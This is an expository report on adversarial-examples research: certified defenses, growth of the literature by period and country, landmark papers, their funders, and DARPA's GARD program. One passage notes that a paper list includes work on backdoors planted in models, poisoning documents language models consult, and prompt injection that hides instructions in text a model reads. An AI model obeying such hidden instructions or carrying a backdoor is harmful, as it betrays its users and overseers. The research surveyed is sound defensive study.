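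The maximum does not depend on the image, so one calculation for each pair of labels covers the whole test set. Computing it exactly at every training step would take too long, but a standard result called duality turns the maximization into a minimization over extra variables. Any values of those variables give a valid bound, so the trainer can adjust them together with the network's weights.

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that it is safer to train on an upper bound on the worst-case loss than on the loss found by an attack. When an attack works badly on a network, the loss looks too low, so training can drift toward networks that merely make the attack fail. Training on an upper bound tends to avoid networks for which the bound is inaccurate, because their loss looks too high.

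Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained a network with 500 hidden units to read handwritten digits, and limited attacks to an epsilon of 0.1. The network misread 4.2 percent of unaltered digits and 16 percent under PGD attack, and the certificate proved that no attack within that limit could raise the error above 35 percent. The true worst case was therefore between 16 and 35 percent. The mathematics came from optimization. The motive was partly safety, since the paper discusses future use in critical infrastructure and Steinhardt had also written about the safety of advanced AI.

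### Wong and Kolter's linear programs

At almost the same time, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University were training networks with a different proof. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replaced each ReLU with a triangle. Suppose that the number entering a ReLU, x, must lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The output z is exactly max(x, 0), but the relaxation allows any z that satisfies

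z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

If x lies between −1 and 3, for example, an input of 0 produces an output of 0, but the relaxation permits any output from 0 to 0.75. All the constraints are now linear, so the worst case can be found by solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently. If the correct label still scores higher than every other label in that worst case, the image is safe.

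Even an efficient solver would be too slow to run for every image and every wrong label during training. Wong and Kolter also used duality, and found they could calculate a valid bound by passing numbers backward through a slightly modified copy of the network, much as ordinary training does. Their approach came from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that remain good when some of the data are uncertain. They describe it as the next step after Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective.

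Wong and Kolter's method worked for deeper networks. With an epsilon of 0.1, their four-layer digit network misclassified 1.80 percent of unaltered images and 4.11 percent under PGD, with a certified error of 5.82 percent. An ordinary network of the same design misclassified 81.68 percent under PGD. Training took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as usual, and the computing required grew with the number of pixels. They considered the method completely infeasible for photographs the size of those in ImageNet.

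They also proposed using certificates on a system in operation, where nobody knows the correct label. If a certificate shows that the network gives the same answer everywhere within epsilon of an input, that input cannot be an adversarial example made by changing an input the network labels correctly by epsilon or less. A system that flags every input without a certificate would catch all such adversarial examples, along with some unaltered inputs.

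Raghunathan's group later developed a tighter semidefinite bound that works for any number of layers. They describe each ReLU exactly with three conditions, z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0, and relax the products as before. The resulting bound accounts for how the units vary together, whereas the linear program treats each one separately. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* compares the methods on 1,000 digits with an epsilon of 0.1. Two of the networks have one hidden layer, and the adversarially trained network has more than one.

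| | Network trained with the first semidefinite bound | Network trained with the linear-programming bound | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under PGD | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Certified error, first semidefinite bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Certified error, linear-programming bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Certified error, later semidefinite bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |

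The two older bounds are useful only for networks trained with them. The later bound also shows that most of the gap between 15 and 35 percent came from the looseness of the older proof rather than from undiscovered attacks. But computing it took about 25 minutes per image, even for these small networks. Zhang proved, for a slightly modified version of the problem, that the later bound is generally exact for networks with one hidden layer, and explained why it is usually loose for networks with several.

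### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is a much cruder method. It keeps track of only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Gowal and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, start with an interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel and describe it by its center μ and half-width r. A layer with weights W and offsets b changes these to

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the sizes of the weights without their signs. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. In the last layer, the image is safe if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

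The bounds can be very loose because intervals ignore how the values of different units depend on each other. Suppose two units always hold the same number, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −2 and 2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the final bounds for an ordinary network are usually worthless.

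Gowal and colleagues found that a network can learn to avoid such errors if the trainer introduces the bounds gradually. They began with an epsilon of zero, as in ordinary training, and raised it slowly while giving more weight to the worst-case scores. With an epsilon of 0.1, the certified error on handwritten digits fell to 2.23 percent, compared with 3.67 percent for the best earlier method. With an epsilon of 0.3, it was 8.05 percent. Mądry and colleagues' network had a higher error rate, 10.7 percent, under an actual attack of the same size.

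Photographs were much harder to certify. On CIFAR-10, with the usual epsilon of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues could guarantee the right answer for only 32.04 percent of the images. Mądry and colleagues' network gets 44 percent right under AutoAttack, but without a guarantee. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the certified accuracy was about 6 percent, even with a smaller epsilon of 1/255.

Gowal and colleagues use interval arithmetic, an old technique from numerical computing, and present their work as a response to broken defenses. Uesato, a co-author, had argued on safety grounds for studying the worst possible input in a paper on adversarial risk earlier that year, so the motives behind this family of methods are also mixed.

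The success of such loose bounds surprised researchers, who had expected tighter ones to train better networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes it to the fact that interval bounds change relatively smoothly as the weights change, which makes them easier to train on. Pure interval training costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, however, so newer methods mix it with adversarial training. One of them calculates the correct label's lead over each other label in two ways, under a PGD attack and by interval bounds, and trains on

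(1 − α) · (lead under attack) + α · (guaranteed lead).

This is adversarial training when α = 0 and interval training when α = 1. Intermediate values give networks that are more accurate but harder to certify, so researchers use a slower exact method for the final proofs. De Palma improved the results further by building a network with ordinary adversarial training and then training the certifiable network to match its internal features.

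### Certificates from random noise

Unlike the methods described so far, which all analyze the inside of a network, randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and counts its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. It was derived from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics about a database without revealing much about any person in it. A program meets the standard if it adds enough randomness that changing one record barely affects the probability of any output.

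Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that robustness requires much the same thing, with pixels in place of records. Their defense, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer so that, for any two images x and x′ within the attacker's limit and any set S of outputs,

P(output for x is in S) ≤ e^γ · P(output for x′ is in S) + δ.

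The numbers γ and δ depend on the amount of noise. The attacker cannot change the winning label if that label's average score is greater than e^(2γ) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^γ)δ. With γ = 0.25, δ = 0.01 and a runner-up at 0.3, for instance, the winner needs an average score above about 0.52. The guarantee holds whatever the network does after adding the noise, so the method works for networks of any size or design. Lecuyer and colleagues, at Columbia University, used it to certify a version of Google's Inception network on full ImageNet photographs, which no one had done before. They cite security as a motive and mention attackers who put stickers on stop signs.

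Their guarantee was weaker than it needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. Suppose that someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every color value in an image. The network then gives the most common label with probability p_A and the next most common with probability p_B. The smoothed classifier answers with the most common label, and no perturbation with an l2 size below

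R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change that answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Within this limit, an attacker could change a single color value by 163 units on the 0-to-255 scale, or 1,000 values by about 5 units each.

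The proof assumes the worst network consistent with these probabilities. When an attacker shifts the image, the noisy copies shift with it, and some may get a different label. Cohen and colleagues showed that the most copies change label when the border between the labels is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. In the example, a shift of 0.64 would then lower the probability of the winning label from 90 percent to 50 percent. Since a network with such a border could exist, no one can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

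Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower limit for p_A. This left at most a 0.1 percent chance of issuing a false certificate. On ImageNet, each certificate took 110 seconds. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the guarantee would reach only about four times σ.

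Increasing σ raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognize. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of the ImageNet photographs they tested, using a classifier that correctly labeled 67 percent of unaltered ones. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12 percent, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 44 percent.

### What still limits certificates

Smoothing works best for the l2 limit, while most research on defenses uses l-infinity, and the two guarantees differ greatly in strength. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an l2 change of about 1.7, so a certificate with a radius of 0.64 would not cover it. The mismatch is worse on larger images, because changing more numbers by the same small amount produces a larger l2 change.

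Certified accuracies therefore mean little without the limit on the attacker's changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 83.8 percent at an l1 radius of 0.5 and 75.7 percent at a radius of 3.0, on a small computer meant for use inside other devices. The l1 radius limits the sum of all the changes. A limit of 3.0 lets an attacker turn three color values from their minimum to their maximum, or change every value by a quarter of a unit on the 0-to-255 scale. Both scores are higher than the 73.7 percent record for adversarial training, but the attacker in that test could change every value by eight units.

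For the l-infinity limit, researchers still work mostly with small images and modest networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests the field's standard seven-layer network on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and 64-by-64-pixel photographs. Even at this scale, exact verification still takes a lot of computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) ran it on a cluster with four high-end graphics processors in each machine. De Palma reports that networks trained for certification are still clearly less accurate on ordinary images than adversarially trained ones, and less robust against actual attacks.

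Smoothing avoids the limit on network size but requires classifying many noisy copies of each image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still used Cohen and colleagues' formula, with 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. A smoothed classifier may also decline to answer when the vote is close. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier declined on 12 percent of ImageNet photographs, and they note that an attacker could deliberately raise this rate.

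The most basic limitation of certified defenses is that a certificate covers only the changes its designers described mathematically, and faster computers would not remove it. A proof about pixels is therefore strong evidence of protection against one kind of attacker but does not cover many others. Wong and Kolter mention patterned eyeglasses and simple rotations, neither of which fits within a small l-infinity limit. For text, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* notes that attackers can reword a sentence without altering its meaning, and that no one has a good mathematical definition of such changes.

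### Two teams with the same idea

Wong and Kolter call Raghunathan's paper "concurrent" with their own, and Raghunathan's team agrees. The teams used different mathematics, and Wong and Kolter gave Raghunathan's team a trained network so that it could compare the two bounds. Training a network together with its proof made certificates useful, and the field did not depend on either team alone for that step.

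The teams' other contributions were harder to replace. Without Wong and Kolter, the first certified defenses would have worked only for networks with one hidden layer, although a DeepMind group published bounds for deeper networks within months. Without Raghunathan's group, researchers might have waited longer for the tighter semidefinite bounds. This delay would probably have mattered less to certified training, which came to rely on interval bounds instead.

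Smoothing developed more sequentially, with groups building on earlier work. Other researchers had already tried adding noise as a defense, but without a proof. Lecuyer and colleagues supplied the first proof, another group improved it using information theory, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible version about a year after the first. A single team made the connection to differential privacy, and no simultaneous discovery shows that another team was about to make it.

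Wong and Kolter developed their certified defense at nearly the same time as Raghunathan's group, so either team could probably have done without the other. The timing is weaker evidence that they could have done without the security community. Both teams cite the failure of defensive distillation, reject exact solvers as too slow to use in training, and test their networks with Mądry and colleagues' PGD attack. Both might have started later if security researchers had not broken so many uncertified defenses.

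## How fast the field grew, and who wrote and paid for its main papers

The papers described so far are a small sample of the literature. Carlini kept a public list meant to include every paper on adversarial examples. In November 2019, Carlini said it had more than 1,000 papers, and in the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gave a total of more than 9,000 in ten years. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda, in Tokyo, has continued the list and had found another 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026, for a total of about 16,500.

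| Period | Papers added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 to November 2019 | just over 1,000 | about 14 |
| November 2019 to September 2025 | about 12,700 | about 180 |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,806 | about 240 |

Monthly output was about thirteen times higher in the second period than in the first. It averaged 180 papers a month in the second period and 240 in the last year, but this difference may not reflect further growth. Output presumably rose during the second period, so by 2025 it was probably well above 180 a month and may already have reached 240. August 2026 had 226 papers, slightly below the last year's average.

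### What the counts include

The last row of the table also comes from a different method. Waseda University selects papers with a text classifier trained on Carlini's list. Like the spam filter in Biggio's example, the classifier adds up the weights of a paper's words, but it gives more importance to words that are rare in other papers. It then converts the total, s, into a probability that the paper belongs on the list:

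probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The Waseda group keeps every paper that the classifier gives at least a 40 percent probability of belonging, so its list includes some papers that, by that estimate, are slightly more likely not to belong.

On papers held back from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, which means it scores a randomly chosen relevant paper above a randomly chosen irrelevant one 99.8 percent of the time. AUC doesn't show how many irrelevant papers pass the 40 percent threshold, and irrelevant papers vastly outnumber relevant ones. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in 200 of 100,000 irrelevant papers, for example, it would add 500 false matches to the list.

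Most of the highest-scoring titles from August 2026 are about adversarial examples in the ordinary sense, such as patterns that hide a person from a thermal camera. But a paper on backdoors, which attackers plant in a model during training, scored 96 percent. The list also includes papers on poisoning the documents a language model consults, and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. A paper on detecting SQL injection, a conventional way of hacking databases, scored 73 percent.

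Some of these papers arguably belong, because a prompt that tricks a language model into misbehaving is an input designed to cause a mistake. Poisoning does not fit the definition, because the attacker changes the training data. The classifier was trained on Carlini's entries, so its high score for a backdoor paper suggests that the original list was broad too. A rise in the total since about 2022 could therefore come largely from research on language models, while work on altered images stays flat or shrinks.

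There is some evidence of this from a narrower topic. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use tables of data, found that the number of papers rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then leveled off. It suggests that interest in generative AI may have drawn researchers away. The review covers only 53 papers, but they appeared in 46 journals and conferences, and many are each about a single application. The titles on the Waseda list are just as varied, covering chest X-rays, satellite images, financial fraud and software that reads printed text. Some of the field's growth seems to have come from specialists in other subjects who tested the standard attacks on their own data.

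Broader definitions give much larger totals. NIST's count of papers on all attacks against machine learning passed 11,000 in three and a half years, while Carlini's list had not reached that number in ten. The trend within one count is therefore more informative than comparing different counts.

### Growth compared with AI research as a whole

AI research as a whole was also growing quickly, so the number of papers on adversarial examples would have increased somewhat anyway. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) showing that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. Computer vision, the subject of most of the experiments described so far, made up about 32 percent of that research and grew by 121 percent.

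Doubling in five years means growing by about 15 percent a year. At that rate, the monthly average of papers on adversarial examples would have risen by a factor of about 2.3 between the first two periods in the table, instead of 13. This comparison is rough, because machine learning probably grew faster than AI as a whole and any new topic grows quickly at first, when it starts from almost nothing. Even so, AI's general growth seems to account for only a modest part of the increase.

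CSET also has better evidence on when the growth began. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that clusters scientific papers by which ones cite each other. They searched it for AI safety terms and found 42 candidate clusters. After reading titles and a sample of abstracts, they kept eight, with 15,197 papers in all. Three of the eight were about robustness, and the largest of these contained 4,406 papers. They estimated that 96 percent of those papers were relevant, almost all of them about adversarial examples.

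The three robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from around 2017. A program or funder that arrived after 2017 cannot have started this growth, though it may have helped sustain it.

The dates are also evidence against the simplest version of the security explanation. Researchers had been studying attacks on spam filters, which faced real attackers, since 2004, but the field boomed only after the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. Security could still explain the boom, because deep networks were also moving into cars, phones and face recognition by 2017, so there was much more to protect. That discovery and the wider use of deep networks came at about the same time, and the counts cannot separate their effects.

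Toner and Acharya classify all of these papers as AI safety research because they define the category by the kind of failure a paper studies, whatever its authors' reasons, and include failures caused by deliberate attacks. The main adversarial examples cluster alone makes up 29 percent of the AI safety research they found. A similar definition of security research could include nearly all of the same papers. These papers are still a small part of AI research. CSET's map has over 1.9 million papers in its AI clusters, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study, so the main adversarial examples cluster is about 0.2 percent of the total.

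### China, India and the United States

Most of the growth since 2019 has been outside the United States. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *adversarial machine learning* page, another CSET project, counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country of their authors' institutions. It defines the field broadly, and its percentages imply about 33,000 articles in total.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
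|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | +105% | 25.9 |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 43.3 |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | +395% | 11.7 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | +23% | 35.0 |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | +89% | 39.8 |

The table does not give yearly numbers, but if each country's output changed by a constant amount each year, China would have gone from about 1,000 articles in 2019 to 2,000 in 2024, and India from about 200 to nearly 1,100. The United States would have fallen from about 1,060 to 960. Toner and Acharya, whose clusters cover a narrower field, found that American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones between 2018 and 2020. The two sources probably differ on 2019 because their definitions of the field differ, but both show rapid growth in China.

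China leads the United States in heavily cited articles as well as in total output. It accounts for 32 percent of the roughly 3,300 heavily cited articles that the Emerging Technology Observatory lists separately, and the United States for 26 percent. The American articles in that group average 226 citations and the Chinese ones 129. Of the ten institutions with the most articles overall, nine are Chinese and one is in Singapore. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the most, with 545, followed by Tsinghua University with 384.

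Companies have written few of the papers. Microsoft leads with 140, followed by Tencent with 128 and Alibaba with 125. The ten most productive companies together wrote at most 836 articles, or about 2.5 percent of the total. If fear of attacks on commercial products drove the growth, the research was still done mostly by university researchers rather than by the companies that owned the products.

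These figures limit how much of the literature any American funder can have paid for directly. An American agency or foundation might still have influenced researchers in Wuhan or Bangalore by paying for the attacks, software and test problems they later used, but a count by country would not show that influence.

The counts also do not show why Chinese researchers chose this subject. Toner and Acharya classify both this subject and interpretability as AI safety, but they found that China lagged much further behind the United States in interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. A general interest in safety would not explain that difference, but an interest in security might, and so might convenience. A student could download a standard network, a set of photographs and a collection of attacks, and try to improve on a published score, while interpretability research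 had no equally simple measure of success.

### Twelve landmark papers

The best-known papers have very different origins from most of the literature. The table lists twelve that shaped the methods described in earlier sections, all from universities and companies in North America and Europe. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the three leading machine learning conferences, ECML PKDD is a European one, and IEEE S&P is the security conference that later accepted Sabre. The years in the first column are when the papers first appeared.

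| Paper | Authors' main field | Venue | Stated reason or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | security of machine learning | ECML PKDD 2013 | find weaknesses in spam filters and malware detectors before attackers do |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | deep learning | ICLR 2014 | understand neural networks |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | deep learning | ICLR 2015 | explain why adversarial examples exist |
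| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | computer security | IEEE S&P 2016 | protect driverless cars, content filters and biometric locks |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | computer security | IEEE S&P 2017 | test networks intended for security-critical uses |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | optimization and algorithms | ICLR 2018 | protect security-critical systems; learn concepts more robustly |
| Wong and Kolter, 2017 | machine learning | ICML 2018 | end the arms race between attacks and defenses |
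| Raghunathan and colleagues, 2018 | machine learning | ICLR 2018 | end the arms race; fix a "serious vulnerability" |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | mainly computer security | ICML 2018 | test published defenses |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | machine learning | ICML 2019 | prove the best possible guarantee for smoothing |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | security and machine learning | NeurIPS 2020 | test published defenses |
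| Croce and Hein, 2020 | machine learning | ICML 2020 | make tests of defenses reliable and comparable |

Ten of the twelve papers appeared at machine learning conferences, including the 2013 malware paper. The other two, on defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack, appeared at a security conference. Security researchers wrote four of the twelve, people from machine learning or optimization wrote seven, and the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues had lead authors from both groups. Security therefore accounts for about a third of the papers by author, but only a sixth by venue.

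Security looks more important when judged by the papers' stated motives. Six of the first eight papers present attackers as a reason for the work, and the two exceptions are by Szegedy's and Goodfellow's teams. None of the eight gives the long-term safety of advanced AI as its reason, although the arguments sometimes overlap. Wong and Kolter, for instance, write that "having a classifier be fooled just once" could have extremely serious consequences, a point that either a security or a safety researcher could have made.

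Authors write introductions to persuade reviewers, so the dangers they describe are worth comparing with their experiments. Papernot and colleagues open with a driverless car that hits another vehicle because someone has slightly altered the other vehicle's body. They then test their defense on handwritten digits and small photographs, which reveal little about moving traffic. They also describe a criminal who alters the handwriting on a check so that the bank's software reads a larger amount, an example closer to the experiments. There is little reason to doubt their stated motive, since they worked in computer security, had a coauthor at an army laboratory and published at a security conference. The evidence for a security motive is weaker for Mądry and colleagues, because their mathematics would be the same if no attacker existed.

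The reasons also change over time. The early papers cite a danger outside the field or a puzzle about neural networks, while the later ones mostly respond to other papers. Wong and Kolter mention that many of the defenses submitted to one conference had failed before review ended, and they offer certified defenses as a way to avoid this. The last four papers in the table all try to test or prove claims about defenses. By 2018, the existing literature gave researchers a good reason to write about adversarial examples, so they didn't have to decide whether security, safety or curiosity had first made the subject worth studying.

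Papers without a security motive are cited the most. Toner and Acharya found that the two most-cited publications in the robustness clusters came from Szegedy's and Goodfellow's teams, and that Goodfellow's had more than 6,000 citations by early 2022. These two papers lead partly because nearly every later paper cites both when it defines an adversarial example. Many later authors said they were motivated by the threat of attackers, so their citations don't mean they shared the earlier teams' curiosity about neural networks.

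### Who paid for the first six papers

Funding that researchers received before the field took off around 2017 is more useful than later funding for explaining what started the growth. The six earliest papers in the table cover that period.

| Paper | Funders acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | regional government of Sardinia; Alexander von Humboldt Foundation |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | none stated |
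| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | none stated |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | US Army Research Laboratory |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | Intel; Qualcomm; Cisco; US Air Force Office of Scientific Research; Hewlett Foundation |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | US National Science Foundation; Google; a Sloan fellowship |

All three of the 2014 paper's authors worked at Google, as did several of the 2013 paper's, so the company covered much of the cost through salaries and computers, even where funding is listed as "None stated". Google had many possible uses for a better understanding of image classifiers, and security was only one of them.

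The other funders also match the authors' fields. Some of the Sardinian money was for a project on sharing multimedia securely over social networks. The Army Research Laboratory paid through a cybersecurity research program, Intel through a center for secure computing, and the Hewlett Foundation through a center for long-term cybersecurity. Mądry's group relied on general science grants and fellowships. None of the six papers lists a funder that specializes in the risks of advanced AI. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang did acknowledge such funders later in 2018, in the paper that extended their certified defense.

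The two military awards were probably not a result of the field's growth, although funders often support subjects that are already succeeding. US government award numbers include the year, and these date from 2012 and 2013, before Szegedy's team had posted its paper. The two National Science Foundation grants that Mądry and colleagues list have numbers from 2011 and 2015. The agencies probably did not set out to create a popular topic either. Papernot, Carlini and Wagner had money for computer security in general, and they chose to spend some of it on a problem that deep learning researchers had just discovered.

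After 2017 it is harder to tell whether funding drove the research or followed it. By then a funder interested in adversarial examples could choose among people who already had well-known papers on the subject, many of whom would have continued without a new grant. Acknowledgments also don't give amounts, so a fellowship that covered one student's living costs looks the same as a contract that paid for a whole laboratory. Carlini and Wagner thank five organizations in their paper, and they would probably still have written it if they had lost the support of any one of them.

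## Military programs: what DARPA and the US Army paid for

Before 2019, research offices of the US Army and Air Force funded computer security in general, and some of the researchers they funded became interested in adversarial examples. Probably only a small part of this money went to adversarial examples, but it reached some of the first people in the field. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, opened a program on adversarial examples called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). GARD was a much larger commitment, but the field was already growing fast when GARD began.

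### Army, air force and civilian grants

The Army Research Laboratory paid for research on defensive distillation through its Cyber Security Collaborative Research Alliance, a group of universities led by Patrick McDaniel of Penn State. The army set up the alliance in 2013 to study how to protect computer networks in general, so the idea of protecting neural networks probably came from the researchers.

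The Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped fund the attack Carlini and Wagner used to break distillation, so US military money supported both sides of the field's best-known early contest. The army may even have had more influence through the defense's failure than it would have had through a modest success, because both teams that invented certified defenses cited that failure. But many other defenses failed in the next two years, and researchers could have learned the same lesson from any of them a little later.

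The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American computer science, also funded this research before GARD began. In 2018 its cybersecurity program committed about $10 million over five years to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which McDaniel led and Evans and Liang joined. That was about $2 million a year, far less than DARPA was about to spend. Still, McDaniel won funding from both the NSF and the military, which suggests that good security researchers interested in this problem did not depend on military money.

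### How DARPA set up GARD

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. A program manager picks a problem and publishes a solicitation, which describes the research the agency wants to buy. Companies and universities send in proposals, and DARPA hires several teams to try different approaches. It tests their work at intervals and ends the program on a fixed date. The solicitation usually divides the work into technical areas, so that one organization can build the tests while others build what will be tested.

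GARD's first manager, Hava Siegelmann, published its solicitation on February 12, 2019, with proposals due in April and a planned start on December 1. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) sets out three aims: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses based on that theory, and realistic tests. The first technical area covered theory and defenses, and DARPA expected to make several awards in it. DARPA planned a single award in the second area, for a testbed, a shared software system for running the tests. No organization could work in both areas. DARPA would separately hire a government evaluator to design the test scenarios and run them on the testbed.

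The program was to last 48 months. In the first 12, the teams would protect models that used a single camera or microphone. In the next 18, they would protect models that used several at once. The last 18 months would add combinations such as sound with video, and defenses that could collect more data before deciding.

DARPA wanted the teams to abandon some of the field's habits. Most researchers altered digital files of still photographs, often small ones. GARD's defense teams had to work with photographs on the scale of ImageNet and with either audio or video. They also had to measure how much computing their defenses used, and each phase had to include at least one test with physical objects. DARPA refused to pay for defenses that worked against only one attack. The program also covered the poisoning of training data.

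The list of excluded topics shows that GARD's motive was security. DARPA left out robustness to ordinary noise, on the grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. A researcher with a safety motive would have cared about both noise and attacks. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA's announcement of the program, does call the problem an "acute safety challenge", but its example is a stop sign that someone had altered to deceive a self-driving car. Sorting programs by their vocabulary would therefore misclassify GARD as a safety program.

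DARPA also described GARD as basic research and excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military data. It told Congress that the Pentagon would need such techniques to rely on machine learning "in contested environments", but it had the teams work on civilian problems and expected them to publish their results. A graduate student could have done much the same research on an NSF grant.

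Another rule barred the teams from inventing new attacks to advance their own research. They had to use attacks that other people had published, and if too few were available, the government would renegotiate the work. The testbed team could adapt published attacks to GARD's scenarios, but the rule still discouraged adaptive attacks, whose importance Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown a year earlier. It also made GARD depend on outside researchers for new attacks.

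### Scores that could exceed what was possible

DARPA planned to judge each defense by comparing four accuracies. N is the accuracy of an ordinary model with no attack, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack of a model with an existing defense, for which DARPA suggested Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. M is the accuracy under attack of a model with the new GARD defense. From these, DARPA calculated two scores:

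DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

The first, the "Defense Figure of Merit", is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers, so a perfect defense scores 1. The second, "Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense", is the accuracy the new defense recovers divided by the accuracy the existing one recovers. The table gives the scores DARPA wanted teams to exceed in each phase.

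| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFOM, all types of data | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| DIBD, images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| DIBD, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

Results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, give an idea of how ambitious these targets were. Suppose an ordinary network classifies 95 percent of the photographs correctly without an attack and none under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network gets 44.0 percent right under AutoAttack, and the record, from 2024, is 73.7 percent. The record network would have a DFOM of 73.7/95, or 0.78, and a DIBD of 73.7/44.0, or 1.7. It would meet one of the two second-phase targets and neither of the third-phase targets, and a DIBD of 3 would be impossible because it would require an accuracy of 132 percent.

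A defense can score 3 only if the existing defense recovers less than about a third of the lost accuracy, and 100 only if it recovers at most about 1 percent. GARD's scenarios were more varied than CIFAR-10, and adversarial training may have recovered that little in some of them, particularly against kinds of attack it had not trained for. In those cases, a high DIBD would partly reflect a weak baseline.

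DARPA has said little in public about how the teams scored. Its web page on the program, *GARD*, lists software, data and training materials, but no results against these targets. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, as saying that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses". That could be true even if every team missed the final targets, since the best defenses anywhere were still far from recovering 95 percent of the lost accuracy on the standard tests.

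### The teams and the budget

Intel announced in April 2020 that it would lead a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" project with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The two planned to make object detectors check whether their detections are coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, an object that appears in one frame of a video and vanishes in the next might be the work of an attacker. Intel had already helped to fund Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, so it was interested in the subject before DARPA offered funding.

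DARPA awarded $3.1 million to a University of Maryland team that included Tom Goldstein and John Dickerson. According to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an article from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, the team wanted to develop better practical defenses, prove that some attacks could not succeed against them, and extend Goldstein and Dickerson's earlier theoretical work. As with Intel, DARPA was funding researchers who had already chosen the subject.

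Other organizations worked on the shared tools: the contractor Two Six Technologies, IBM, the University of Chicago, Google Research and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. MITRE produced test scenarios, a task the solicitation had assigned to the government evaluator.

In its March 2019 budget request, DARPA listed $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal 2019 and asked for $17.2 million for fiscal 2020. For fiscal 2024, the program's last year, the Pentagon requested $10 million. These are planned amounts, so actual spending may have differed. If the budget for each of the three years in between was $10 million to $17 million, the whole program cost about $63 million to $85 million.

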